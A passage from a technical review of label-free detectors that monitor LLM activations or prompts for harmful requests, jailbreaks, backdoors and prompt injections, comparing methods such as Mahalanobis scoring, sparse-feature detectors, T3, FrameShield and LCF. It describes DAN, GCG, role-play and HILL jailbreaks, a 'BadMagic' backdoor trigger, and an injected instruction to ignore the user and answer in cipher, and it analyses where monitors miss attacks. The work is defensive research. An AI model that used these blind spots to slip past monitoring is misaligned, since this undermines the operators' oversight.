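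A shift of five standard deviations was enough to flag (0, 5) in two dimensions, but it is very hard to detect here because it adds only 25 to a quantity that already varies by about 90 from one harmless prompt to the next. The detector would flag about 2% of harmful prompts shifted this far, compared with 1% of harmless ones, and its AUROC would be about 0.58. A detector that measured only the correct direction and flagged only the correct side would catch half of the harmful prompts with a shift of just 2.33 standard deviations.

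In general, the required δ² is about 2.33 × √(2d), so the shift δ grows with the fourth root of the dimension d. It is about 10 standard deviations in the 896 dimensions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 4 in the 15 dimensions that Derya and Sunar use. Real activations are likely to require larger shifts than an exact Gaussian. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, if the overall distance from the mean varies by an extra 5% across harmless prompts, the standard deviation of D² rises from 90.5 to about 420 and the required shift exceeds 30.

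This problem affects only signals concentrated in a few directions. The score adds up squared shifts over all directions, so a shift of 0.23 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions raises it about as much as a shift of 14.5 in a single direction. Adding up small shifts may help detect jailbreaks, which often differ from ordinary prompts in length, format, style and subject all at once. A plainly worded harmful request might differ in little besides its harmfulness. If the model encodes harmfulness as one direction, the full Mahalanobis score is badly suited to detecting such a request.

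Unlabelled traffic can help locate the direction in which attacks shift the activations, if many attacks share it. Johnston and colleagues tested a method that first rescales new activations so that harmless ones would have variance 1 in every direction. It then gives more weight to directions in which the new data have excess variance. If a share ε of the traffic is shifted by δ, the variance along the shared direction rises from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ². If 1% of the traffic is attacks and the shift is five standard deviations, the variance is 1.25, which is easy to miss among 4,096 directions unless the batch is very large. Anomalies were common in Johnston and colleagues' test data, so their task was easier than an operator's search for rare attacks.

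### Traffic that changes a little everywhere

The same arithmetic makes the detector very sensitive to small changes in harmless traffic that are spread across many directions. Suppose the variance of harmless activations grows by 5% in every direction, perhaps because users start asking about more subjects. The average D² rises from 4,096 to about 4,301, just below the threshold of 4,307. The false positive rate rises from 1% to almost 50%, even though the change in any single direction is too small to notice.

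Estimation error can have a similar effect. With 165,000 reference prompts, D² averages 4,096 on the prompts used in the fit and about 4,200 on new harmless prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of the fitted prompts would flag about 13% of new harmless ones, even if the activations were perfectly Gaussian and the traffic had not changed. A threshold set on harmless prompts kept out of the fit is more accurate.

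A new kind of harmless traffic, such as the Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues tested, increases D² just as an attack would. Johnston and colleagues accidentally created an extreme shift of this kind in a dataset of questions about city populations. The correct answer was always "true" in one set of normal examples and never "true" in the normal examples used for testing. Detection on this dataset was poor for Llama 3.1 8B, but the shift may not be the main cause, because detection was also poor on a sentiment dataset without such an extreme shift.

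### Why low density does not prove abnormality

A better density estimate would fix several of these problems, but low density would still be weak evidence that a prompt is abnormal. Normalizing flows, which are networks that learn a density by transforming data into a simple distribution through reversible steps, have shown this problem. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a flow that was trained on pictures of clothing but assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The paper attributes this to flows learning correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to their training pictures.

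*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that the region where a model's density is highest may not be where typical samples lie. For example, a Gaussian's density is highest at the mean, but in 4,096 dimensions nearly all samples lie about 64 standard deviations from it. A typicality test therefore flags log-densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a Gaussian, this means flagging prompts whose D² is far above or far below d. An activation exactly at the mean would get the best possible Mahalanobis score but fail the typicality test badly.

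Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that neither rule is safe, even with a perfect density estimate, because density depends on the coordinates. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record y = x³ instead, we lose no information, since a cube root recovers x. The density of y is the old density divided by the slope of the transformation, 3x², which gives 2/(3x). The value that was 0.9 now has density 0.74 and the value that was 0.1 has density 6.7, so the value that was 0.9 now looks more anomalous.

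Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, stretching a single coordinate can make the density in the new coordinates equal that score at every point. Their proof requires the original density to be positive everywhere in a convex region. In two or more dimensions, they also show how to swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Transforming activations until they are perfectly Gaussian therefore does not ensure that the abnormal ones end up far from the center.

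They argue that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same answer in any reversible coordinate system, because changing coordinates does not change the object. The Mahalanobis distance partly meets this requirement. Rotating or rescaling the activations and refitting the Gaussian leaves every distance the same, because μ and Σ change to match. The remedies for small reference sets lose some of this stability, since shrinkage depends on the units of each coordinate and a diagonal fit depends on the choice of axes. Nonlinear changes of coordinates alter even the exact distance. A model's layers apply such changes, and the Gaussian gives no reason to prefer one layer's coordinates to another's.

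Training shapes activations, and if the linear representation hypothesis is right, their directions correspond to meaningful concepts. That is a good reason to try the method on activations instead of raw text, but the proof still applies. Le Lan and Dinh extend it to representations that contain only relevant information and whose axes match meaningful variables. Even there, a reversible change to individual axes can alter the density ranking. An engineer therefore has to test whether harmful prompts have low density in a given layer.

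### What the missing half of the ratio costs

The likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless density does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. When both densities are known, thresholding this ratio gives the highest possible recall at a given false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

It also removes the dilution. If harmful activations have the same covariance as harmless ones and a shift of δ standard deviations along one direction, the logarithm of the ratio is

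δz − δ²/2,

where z is the new activation's position along that direction, in standard deviations. The other 4,095 directions drop out. In this example, not knowing the harmful distribution raises the shift needed for 50% recall from 2.33 to 14.5 standard deviations.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that scoring by harmless density alone treats the harmful density as uniform. But a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x³, so an engineer who chooses a layer and a set of coordinates is in effect guessing how harmful prompts are distributed, usually without saying so.

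Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee performance better than random chance without some such assumption about which abnormal distributions matter. For any detector that flags 1% of harmless prompts, there could be attacks whose activations all fall among those of the 99% that it passes. Its recall on those attacks would be zero, worse than flagging 1% of prompts at random. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites later theorems showing that detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions.

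The two 2021 papers give different explanations for why the image models failed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame poor estimation. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this conclusion depends on assuming that normal and abnormal data never overlap. If they never overlap, a perfect model would give abnormal data a density of zero, so the failures must come from imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh argue that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either kind of data creates an overlap, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies fall outside the range of normal data.

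This dispute matters less for a Mahalanobis detector, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere and so cannot be the perfect model that assigns zero density to every attack. It is also doubtful that harmful and harmless prompts can be completely separated, since the same prompt, such as a question about how a piece of malware spreads, can come from a security researcher or a criminal.

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that likelihood ratios are a principled method, not just a patch for density scores. Le Lan and Dinh also consider ratios more promising, but note that someone must still choose the second density. They suggest, among other options, a blurred copy of the distribution of normal data or a broader distribution that contains it. Neither requires harmful examples, but each is a guess about where anomalies lie.

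Johnston and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to trusted examples and another to unlabelled test examples, a mixture of normal and anomalous, and compared the likelihoods under the two. They had few examples relative to the number of dimensions, so they first had to discard the directions in which the trusted examples showed no variance. On average, detectors with access to the test data did modestly better than those without it. They also tried a relative Mahalanobis score, which compares the main Gaussian with a cruder background one, but it did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments, and they dropped it.

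## Scoring with mixtures, neighbours and sparse features

Fitting a single Gaussian assumes that harmless activations form one elliptical cluster. Other scores replace that assumption with a different one about where harmless activations lie. Most of them need only harmless data for fitting, so they still lack the likelihood ratio's term for harmful activations.

### Several Gaussians instead of one

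A Gaussian mixture describes harmless activations as a weighted sum of K Gaussians,

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the weights add up to 1. The anomaly score is −log p(x). Take the earlier example of programming questions and small talk, which cluster at −10 and +10 with a standard deviation of 1. A mixture of two Gaussians places a prompt at 0 ten standard deviations from either cluster, and a prompt at 15 five from the nearer one. The single Gaussian had ranked 0 as the most normal point of all.

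The mixture allows several clusters but still assumes that each is Gaussian. It can also need far more data, because 50 full covariance matrices in 4,096 dimensions have about 420 million distinct entries. Chen and colleagues tested mixtures in which each component had a diagonal covariance matrix. Even 100 such components have only about 820,000 parameters, a tenth as many as one full covariance matrix. Ignoring correlations does less damage here than in a single Gaussian, since several axis-aligned ellipses in a row can follow a slanted cloud of points. The engineer has to choose the number of components, and the best number varied from 10 to 100 between models.

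### Boundaries and nearest neighbours

A one-class support vector machine does not estimate a density. It draws a boundary around the reference activations x₁, …, xₙ using the function

f(x) = α₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + αₙ exp(−γ‖x − xₙ‖²) − ρ.

Each exponential measures how similar x is to one reference activation. Training sets the weights α, many of which are usually zero, and the offset ρ. The boundary lies where f is zero, and the anomaly score is −f. The setting ν caps the share of reference examples that may fall outside the boundary.

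This method assumes that distance in activation space reflects similarity, on a scale set by γ, but it doesn't assume any number or shape of clusters. Chen and colleagues first rescaled each coordinate to variance 1, so the average squared distance between two harmless activations in Llama 3 8B is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. They chose γ = 0.01 for that model, so the similarity at the average distance is about e⁻⁸², which is practically zero. Only unusually close reference examples affect the score, so the detector behaves much like a nearest-neighbour method.

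A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th nearest reference activation, or the average distance to the nearest k. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the reference set has to contain activations close to those of every ordinary prompt.

In many dimensions, distances carry little information. Suppose harmless activations had 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. The distance between two of them would average 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. An attack shifted by five standard deviations in one direction would lie about 90.65 from a typical harmless prompt. Extra dimensions therefore weaken neighbour distances just as they weaken the Mahalanobis distance. In 22 dimensions, the squared distance would average 44 with a standard deviation of about 13, and the same shift would add 25. A detector that used only a few dimensions could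 detect much smaller shifts, provided that the attack shows up in those dimensions.

### Reconstruction error and learned centres

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an activation x and rebuilds it as x̂. The anomaly score is the error, ‖x − x̂‖². This method assumes that harmless activations lie near some surface with far fewer dimensions, rather than in an ellipse, and that a network trained on them will rebuild other activations badly. The second assumption can fail, because a network that has learned how concepts combine in harmless text may rebuild a harmful activation just as accurately.

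Deep SVDD trains a network to map harmless activations close to a single point and scores a new activation by its distance from that point. CVDD uses several points. Both train only on harmless examples, so nothing in training prevents the network from mapping harmful activations close to the same points.

### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues look for the relevant dimensions with a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation a into a list of 16,384 feature strengths,

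z = max(0, Wa + b),

where W and b are learned and the maximum applies to each feature separately. Training minimises the error in rebuilding a from z, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero, so typically only about 100 features are active in any one input.

This sparsity alone doesn't reduce the number of dimensions a detector must consider, because different inputs may use different features. Chen and colleagues rely on a stronger property, local sparsity, which means that similar inputs use largely the same features. A harmless input and all the harmless inputs within some distance of it form a neighbourhood. Local sparsity holds if the number of features active in at least one input in a neighbourhood is, on average, much smaller than 16,384. For example, answers about programming might share 200 features, and recipes a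 different 200. A detector that compares programming answers only with each other would then need to consider 200 numbers.

As evidence, the paper counts how many principal components explain 90% of the variance within each cluster of harmless activations. The median count ranged from 17.5 to 40.5 across five models. The calculation first restricts each cluster to its 50 to 400 most frequently active features, depending on the model, so it shows that those features vary together but not that the remaining features are inactive.

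### Measuring distance among sparse features

The simpler of the two detectors that Chen and colleagues built is called FreqMask-KM. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Encode every harmless activation with the sparse autoencoder.
2. Sort the results into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places cluster centres so as to make the squared distances from examples to their nearest centre small.
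3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole reference set and keep only the most frequent 25 to 400. This list is the mask.

To score a new activation, the detector encodes it and finds the nearest centre μ using all 16,384 features. It then adds up the differences from that centre over the features in the mask:

s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, for each feature j in the mask.

Suppose the mask has three features and the nearest centre has strengths 5, 2 and 0. An activation with strengths 9, 1 and 0 scores 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. A feature outside the mask adds nothing to this sum, however strong it is.

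FreqMask-KM uses no covariance matrix, so it treats a one-unit difference the same in every feature and every cluster. Replacing its plain sum with a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster gave worse results on three of the five larger models and only slightly better results on the other two. In Llama 3 8B, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.848, against 0.937 for the plain sum. Chen and colleagues suggest that on most models the clusters had too few examples for a reliable covariance matrix.

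The mask is the same for every cluster, which fits poorly with the idea of local sparsity. When Chen and colleagues gave each cluster a mask of its own most frequent features, the average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790, possibly because a cluster's own mask leaves out features that are normally inactive in that cluster. A harmful input may stand out by activating one of those features.

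The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a mask for each cluster that keeps few features but still rebuilds the cluster's activations accurately. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the autoencoder's weights, for each cluster. The anomaly score is the adjusted autoencoder's error in rebuilding a new activation, so this is a reconstruction method with a separate model for each kind of harmless text. Training took about an hour on one older graphics card, compared with ten minutes for FreqMask-KM. The adapters raised the AUROC on four models but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss 20B and by 0.033 on Qwen2-1.5B, so Chen and colleagues left them out for those two.

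They also compared harmful and harmless examples in the same cluster by listing, for each group, the masked features active in more than half of the examples. The two lists were almost identical. In the median cluster, the shared features made up at least 94% of all features on either list. FreqMask-KM therefore works mainly by detecting unusual strengths in familiar features. The comparison covers only features in the mask, so harmful examples might also activate rarer features outside it. LearnedMask-LoRA could still detect these, because it cannot rebuild the part of an activation that depends on features it has dropped.

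### What the theorem bounds

The theorem mentioned earlier compares the fitted FreqMask-KM detector with the one that unlimited harmless data would produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of harmless inputs on which the two disagree is at most

η + L [ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ)))].

As before, n is the size of the reference set, K the number of clusters and π the share of traffic in the smallest one. The number s is the largest count of masked features that vary within any single cluster. The constants v and B limit how far harmless activations lie from their centres, and L limits how many of them have scores close to the threshold. The last two terms describe clustering errors, where η is the share of new harmless inputs assigned to the wrong cluster and ρ is the resulting error in the centres.

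The important feature of this bound is that it contains s where we might have expected 16,384. If inputs really are locally sparse, the sampling error is manageable, and making the reference set four times larger halves it. The size of the dictionary, d, matters only through a logarithm, in a condition for finding the right mask:

n ≥ 8 ln(4d/δ) / g².

Here g is the difference in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. With δ at 5% and the roughly 165,000 examples used for fitting, the guarantee requires g to be at least 2.6 percentage points, which is a large gap for a mask of 400 features. In Llama 3 8B, extending the mask from 400 features to 1,600 left the AUROC unchanged, which suggests that features near the cut-off are rarely active and have nearly equal frequencies. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover this detector, although confusing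 one rare feature with another would hardly change its scores.

The theorem also gives no bounds on η and ρ. It assumes that the sparse autoencoder was trained on separate data, but in the experiments the autoencoder and the clusters were fitted to data from the same harmless pool.

The largest gap is that the bound covers only harmless inputs, so it would hold even if the detector missed every attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the question of separation "cannot be answered from local sparsity alone". Only an experiment with harmful data can show whether harmful inputs are far from harmless ones.

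### Six models and three kinds of harmful data

Chen and colleagues ran that experiment on six models, with about 314,000 harmful examples for each. The examples came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks produced by eight methods). Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the recall at a 5% false positive rate, both averaged over the three kinds of data.

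| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.993 / 96% | 0.972 / 91% | 0.993 / 96% | 0.990 / 95% | 0.983 / 94% | 0.982 / 88% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 / 68% | 0.937 / 46% | 0.915 / 43% | 0.900 / 54% | 0.856 / 26% | 0.762 / 29% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 / 69% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.917 / 58% | 0.919 / 72% | 0.904 / 64% | 0.794 / 36% |
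| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.942 / 64% | 0.925 / 73% | 0.861 / 62% | 0.780 / 34% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.892 / 46% | 0.913 / 41% | 0.914 / 46% | 0.843 / 42% | 0.901 / 64% | 0.756 / 26% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 / 69% | 0.841 / 19% | 0.885 / 25% | 0.850 / 57% | 0.886 / 51% | 0.756 / 22% |
| CVDD | 0.712 / 36% | 0.665 / 35% | 0.705 / 42% | 0.706 / 43% | 0.672 / 35% | 0.545 / 13% |
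| Deep SVDD | 0.389 / 2% | 0.475 / 4% | 0.389 / 4% | 0.535 / 8% | 0.665 / 12% | 0.507 / 6% |

On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best detector without labels reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.942, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for the probe. The gap in recall was wider, with the Mahalanobis detector catching 41% to 64% of harmful examples and the probe catching 91% to 96%. On Llama 3 8B, even the best detector without labels missed more than half. The probe had the advantage of training on the same kinds of harm as the test. Feng and colleagues' guard model lost most of its recall on kinds of harm it had not seen, so a probe might also do worse on new attacks, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

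Deep SVDD performed poorly, scoring worse than chance on three models. CVDD did somewhat better. When Chen and colleagues replaced CVDD's trained network with the sparse autoencoder, the method's average AUROC on the larger models rose from 0.692 to 0.806.

No detector was best on every model. FreqMask-KM had the best AUROC without labels on Ministral and Llama 3, the mixture on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and LearnedMask-LoRA on Gemma and Qwen2. The one-class support vector machine had the best recall on Ministral and nearly the worst on Llama 3. This is a problem for an operator who has no harmful examples and cannot tell which detector suits the model.

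Tuning matters as much as the choice of detector. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 on Ministral with 50 clusters, but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. Chen and colleagues say they cannot explain this. On Gemma, training the sparse autoencoder for 20 passes over the data instead of 10 lowered the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.627. An operator who picked these settings without harmful examples should expect results below those in the table, and even lower ones if users sent new kinds of harmless prompts.

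Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. Some of the evidence supports this. Restricting the score to frequent features raised the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, though it made little difference on the other four models. But without a sparse autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture averaged 0.893 and 0.903 on the larger models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two sparse detectors. If every success by another method counts as implicit use of local sparsity, it's hard to see what result could count against the claim. The experiment is a good reason to try sparse features, but weaker evidence that they are necessary.

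### Neighbours in a separate encoder

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) combine nearest neighbours with a mixture or a one-class support vector machine. Their detector, T3, passes each prompt through three separate sentence encoders instead of reading the protected model's activations. These encoders are smaller networks that turn similar texts into similar vectors. An operator can therefore use T3 with any chatbot, but T3 cannot detect anything that appears only in the chatbot's own processing.

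For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside it, and what share. With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. The mixture or support vector machine learns what these numbers look like for harmless prompts, so T3 makes no assumption about the shape of the original vectors.

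The second kind of ball makes a prompt's score depend on the rest of its batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, for harmless prompts in a batch of n, the expected share of reference prompts inside the ball is k/n. With k = 5, this is 5% in a batch of 100 and 0.5% in a batch of 1,000. If a batch contains many similar attacks, their balls will be small and may contain no reference prompts, even if each attack looks fairly ordinary on its own. A single attack among ordinary prompts would have a larger ball and could be harder to detect.

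This may have helped T3 in its tests. On AdvBench, whose prompts share a sentence template, the mixture version had an AUROC of 0.968. An ordinary Gaussian mixture on the vectors from one encoder had an AUROC of 0.274, so it rated harmful prompts as more typical than harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues had to adapt many of their comparison methods from image recognition, so poor adaptation could also explain some of the difference.

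T3's reference set held about 40,000 harmless instructions and conversations from three public collections. Its results depend heavily on the type of harm. The support vector version had AUROCs from 0.963 to 0.994 on six collections of toxic language and hate speech, but 0.608 on BeaverTails, where catching 95% of harmful prompts meant flagging 88% of harmless ones. DuoGuard, a guard model, had an AUROC of 0.853 on BeaverTails. Several of the hate speech collections consist of social media posts, which differ from requests to an assistant in more than their harmfulness. Harmful requests look much more like harmless requests than these posts do.

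The tests in other languages have a similar weakness. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 for toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, although the reference set was in English. But Ganguly and colleagues drew the harmless test prompts from the same collections as the reference set, so a detector that flagged everything written in Hindi would pass the Hindi test. Feng and colleagues' experience with Swahili suggests this is a risk.

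Ganguly and colleagues write that detectors of this kind succeed when safe and harmful content occupy separable regions and fail when the regions overlap. Their example of overlap is HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. They treated preferred replies as safe and rejected ones as harmful, and no method they tried did much better than chance. The vectors for the two replies in a pair were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This is a hard test, because a rejected reply is only less preferred and may be harmless.

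The T3 paper argues that disguising an attack does not necessarily make it overlap with harmless prompts. HILL, a jailbreak method, rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student. T3 detected the rewritten requests with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 4.4% at 95% recall. This is encouraging, but HILL's rewrites share a style. Unless the harmless test prompts include real students' questions, a detector could do well by recognising the style alone.

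### Scoring how a request is framed

A detector can also target a jailbreak's style deliberately. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's goal from its framing. For example, an attacker who wants help cheating in an online exam might frame the request as a scene in a film script. Their detector, FrameShield, scores only the framing. It still assumes that harmless data are roughly Gaussian, but the data are framing vectors extracted from the activations.

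Farzam and colleagues trained a small network to split each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. For training data, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and benign prompts, which gave about 6,300 prompts. Many pairs of these prompts share a goal but not a framing, or a framing but not a goal. Training moves the framing vectors of two prompts closer together if the prompts share a framing and further apart if they don't, and does the same for goal vectors and goals. It also requires that an activation's goal and framing vectors together contain enough information to rebuild it.

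FrameShield then estimates a mean and covariance from the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It finds the r principal directions that explain 80% of the variance and leaves them out of the score:

s = zᵣ₊₁²/vᵣ₊₁ + … + z_d²/v_d.

As before, zᵢ is the distance from the mean along direction i and vᵢ is the variance in that direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance computed without the most variable directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 100 and 1, FrameShield would drop the first direction, so the point (10, 0) would score 0 and (0, 5) would score 25. Johnston and colleagues tested the opposite choice, keeping only the most variable directions. FrameShield's choice makes sense if benign framings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the others, and if attacks lie unusually far from the mean in those other directions.

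Across eight models, a version that reads the last layer classified 58% to 82% of prompts correctly. A version that picks its layer using benign and harmful prompts reached 74% to 94%. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, reached 59% to 75%. These accuracies are for the paper's own set of rewritten prompts, so they are not comparable with the AUROCs above.

Goal and framing are only partly separated. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explained 18%. FrameShield is also not a safe-only detector, because the network that extracts the framing was trained partly on jailbreaks. Since FrameShield scores only the framing, it is unlikely to flag a bluntly worded request for bomb-making instructions, which has no unusual framing. It may also flag a harmless request for a film script if the benign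 prompts contain few such requests.

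## Scoring how a prompt moves through the layers

Most detectors described so far read a single layer, and an engineer without harmful examples has no reliable way to choose that layer. Two methods published in 2026 avoid the choice by using every layer. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints (LCF) measures how unusual each layer's update to the activation is. Zhang and colleagues' Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares a prompt with harmless and harmful reference prompts at each layer and checks whether the sequence of results is unusual.

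### Why one layer may not be enough

The layer that best separates harmful from harmless inputs differs between models. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested supervised probes for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as an email. The middle layer gave the best AUROC on Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. On Qwen3.5, early layers were best, and the middle layer's AUROC was 0.08 lower. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also found that the injection signal peaked at different depths across eight models.

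A probe on a badly chosen layer can miss most harmful prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts, while one on an early layer blocked 21. Both blocked under 2% of the harmless prompts in the calibration set.

The best layer also depends on the attack. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) introduced LCF in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* and worked mainly on backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In one case, adding the word "BadMagic" to an ordinary question made the model reply "You are stupid!" Across 14 backdoors in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the best single layer for detecting triggered prompts ranged from 3 to 29. Two kinds of jailbreak stood out most in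 the first six layers, and plainly harmful requests in the middle ones.

Combining layers can also make a detector steadier. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) found that detectors using a single layer of Qwen3-4B could identify prompt injections accurately overall but often had unstable false positive or false negative rates. Combining votes from several layers kept the false positive rate steadier.

### How LCF scores a prompt

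LCF starts from the activations at the last token of the prompt, one for each layer, and subtracts each from the next:

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. In a residual stream, this difference is the update that one layer adds. An activation contains everything that earlier layers added, so an unusual update at layer 3 shifts every later activation too. If the later layers behave normally, only one of the differences is unusual.

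The next step scales each coordinate by how much it varies on clean data. Min and colleagues run 200 harmless prompts through the model and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate of every update. The score for one layer is

s_ℓ = √( Σ ((δ_ℓj − μ_ℓj)/σ_ℓj)² ), summed over the coordinates j.

This is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, applied to updates instead of activations.

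Layers differ in their typical scores, so LCF rescales each s_ℓ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the clean prompts. A prompt is now a list z of 32 numbers in Llama 3 8B, and the final anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of that list:

D = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

Here Σ describes how the scores of different layers vary together. It has 528 distinct entries for 32 layers, compared with 8.4 million for the activations of a single layer, so 200 prompts give a much better estimate of it. Min and colleagues still apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data. D counts deviations in both directions, so a layer whose update is unusually close to the average also raises the score.

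LCF sets the threshold using the same 200 prompts. For each prompt, it refits Σ on the other 199 and scores the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, which should give a false positive rate of 10%. The system checks D before the model writes anything and returns a fixed message if D is above the threshold. The check slows the model by less than 0.1%.

LCF uses no attack examples to fit its model or set its threshold. But Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama 3, including attention patterns and changes in the predicted next word, and report that the layer updates best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. If that comparison guided the design, LCF is not strictly safe-only.

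The false positive rates averaged above 10% for every model and every kind of attack. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should also make some of these averages too low. A bias seems more likely. As they describe it, the leave-one-out step refits only Σ, while μ and σ still come from all 200 prompts, so each calibration prompt looks slightly more typical than it is. If the 4,096 coordinates of an update were independent and Gaussian, s² would average about 4,076 for the calibration prompts and 4,158 for new harmless ones, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

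### What LCF detected

Min and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They planted 14 backdoors in each, covering seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours (insulting the user and refusing ordinary requests). They tested jailbreaks and prompt injections on the original models. Some jailbreaks were "DAN" templates, which tell the model to act as an AI without rules, and others were softer role-play requests. The rest were GCG suffixes, strings of odd characters found by a computer search. Each injection was either an unrelated task or malicious code.

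| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| *False positive rate, backdoor tests* | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| DAN jailbreaks flagged | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG jailbreaks flagged | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play jailbreaks flagged | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plainly harmful requests flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
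| *False positive rate, jailbreak tests* | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Injected tasks flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code flagged, in emails | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code flagged, in coding questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| *False positive rate, emails / coding questions* | 15% / 17% | 14% / 13% | 14% / 14% | 15% / 19% |

Before LCF, nearly all the backdoor attacks succeeded. Much of the remaining success with LCF comes from two backdoors, one in Llama 3 and one in Qwen2.5 14B, where about 77% of attacks still got through. These two backdoored models misbehaved even without the trigger, so the bad behaviour was already present on the calibration prompts and counted as normal. Min and colleagues exclude both from their headline average success rates, which are 4.2% for Llama 3 and 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B.

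The results for plainly harmful requests fit the earlier argument that a sum over thousands of coordinates dilutes a signal concentrated in a few directions. On Llama 3, LCF had an AUROC of 0.927 for DAN templates and 0.647 for the same kind of harmful request without a jailbreak. LLMScan is a supervised detector that measures how the model's internal computation changes when parts of it are skipped or replaced. It reached 0.986 on the requests without a jailbreak, so the information needed to detect them was available inside the model. LLMScan needed labelled attacks and 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt.

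On Qwen2.5 14B, LCF's AUROC for the plain requests was 0.937, close to LLMScan's 0.981. Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. The Qwen results fit this explanation, but Min and colleagues tested only two sizes, and the clean prompts came from a different source than the harmful ones. The larger model's activations may simply reflect more of the differences between the two datasets.

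The injection results are impressive but come from an easy test. One injected instruction, labelled as an assistant instruction, was to ignore the user's question and answer in cipher. Adding it to an email raised the email's score on Llama 3 from 3.5 to 19.0, with the threshold at 5.2. Malicious code placed among other code did not always raise the score. One coding question scored 4.2 when clean and 3.7 with the malicious code added.

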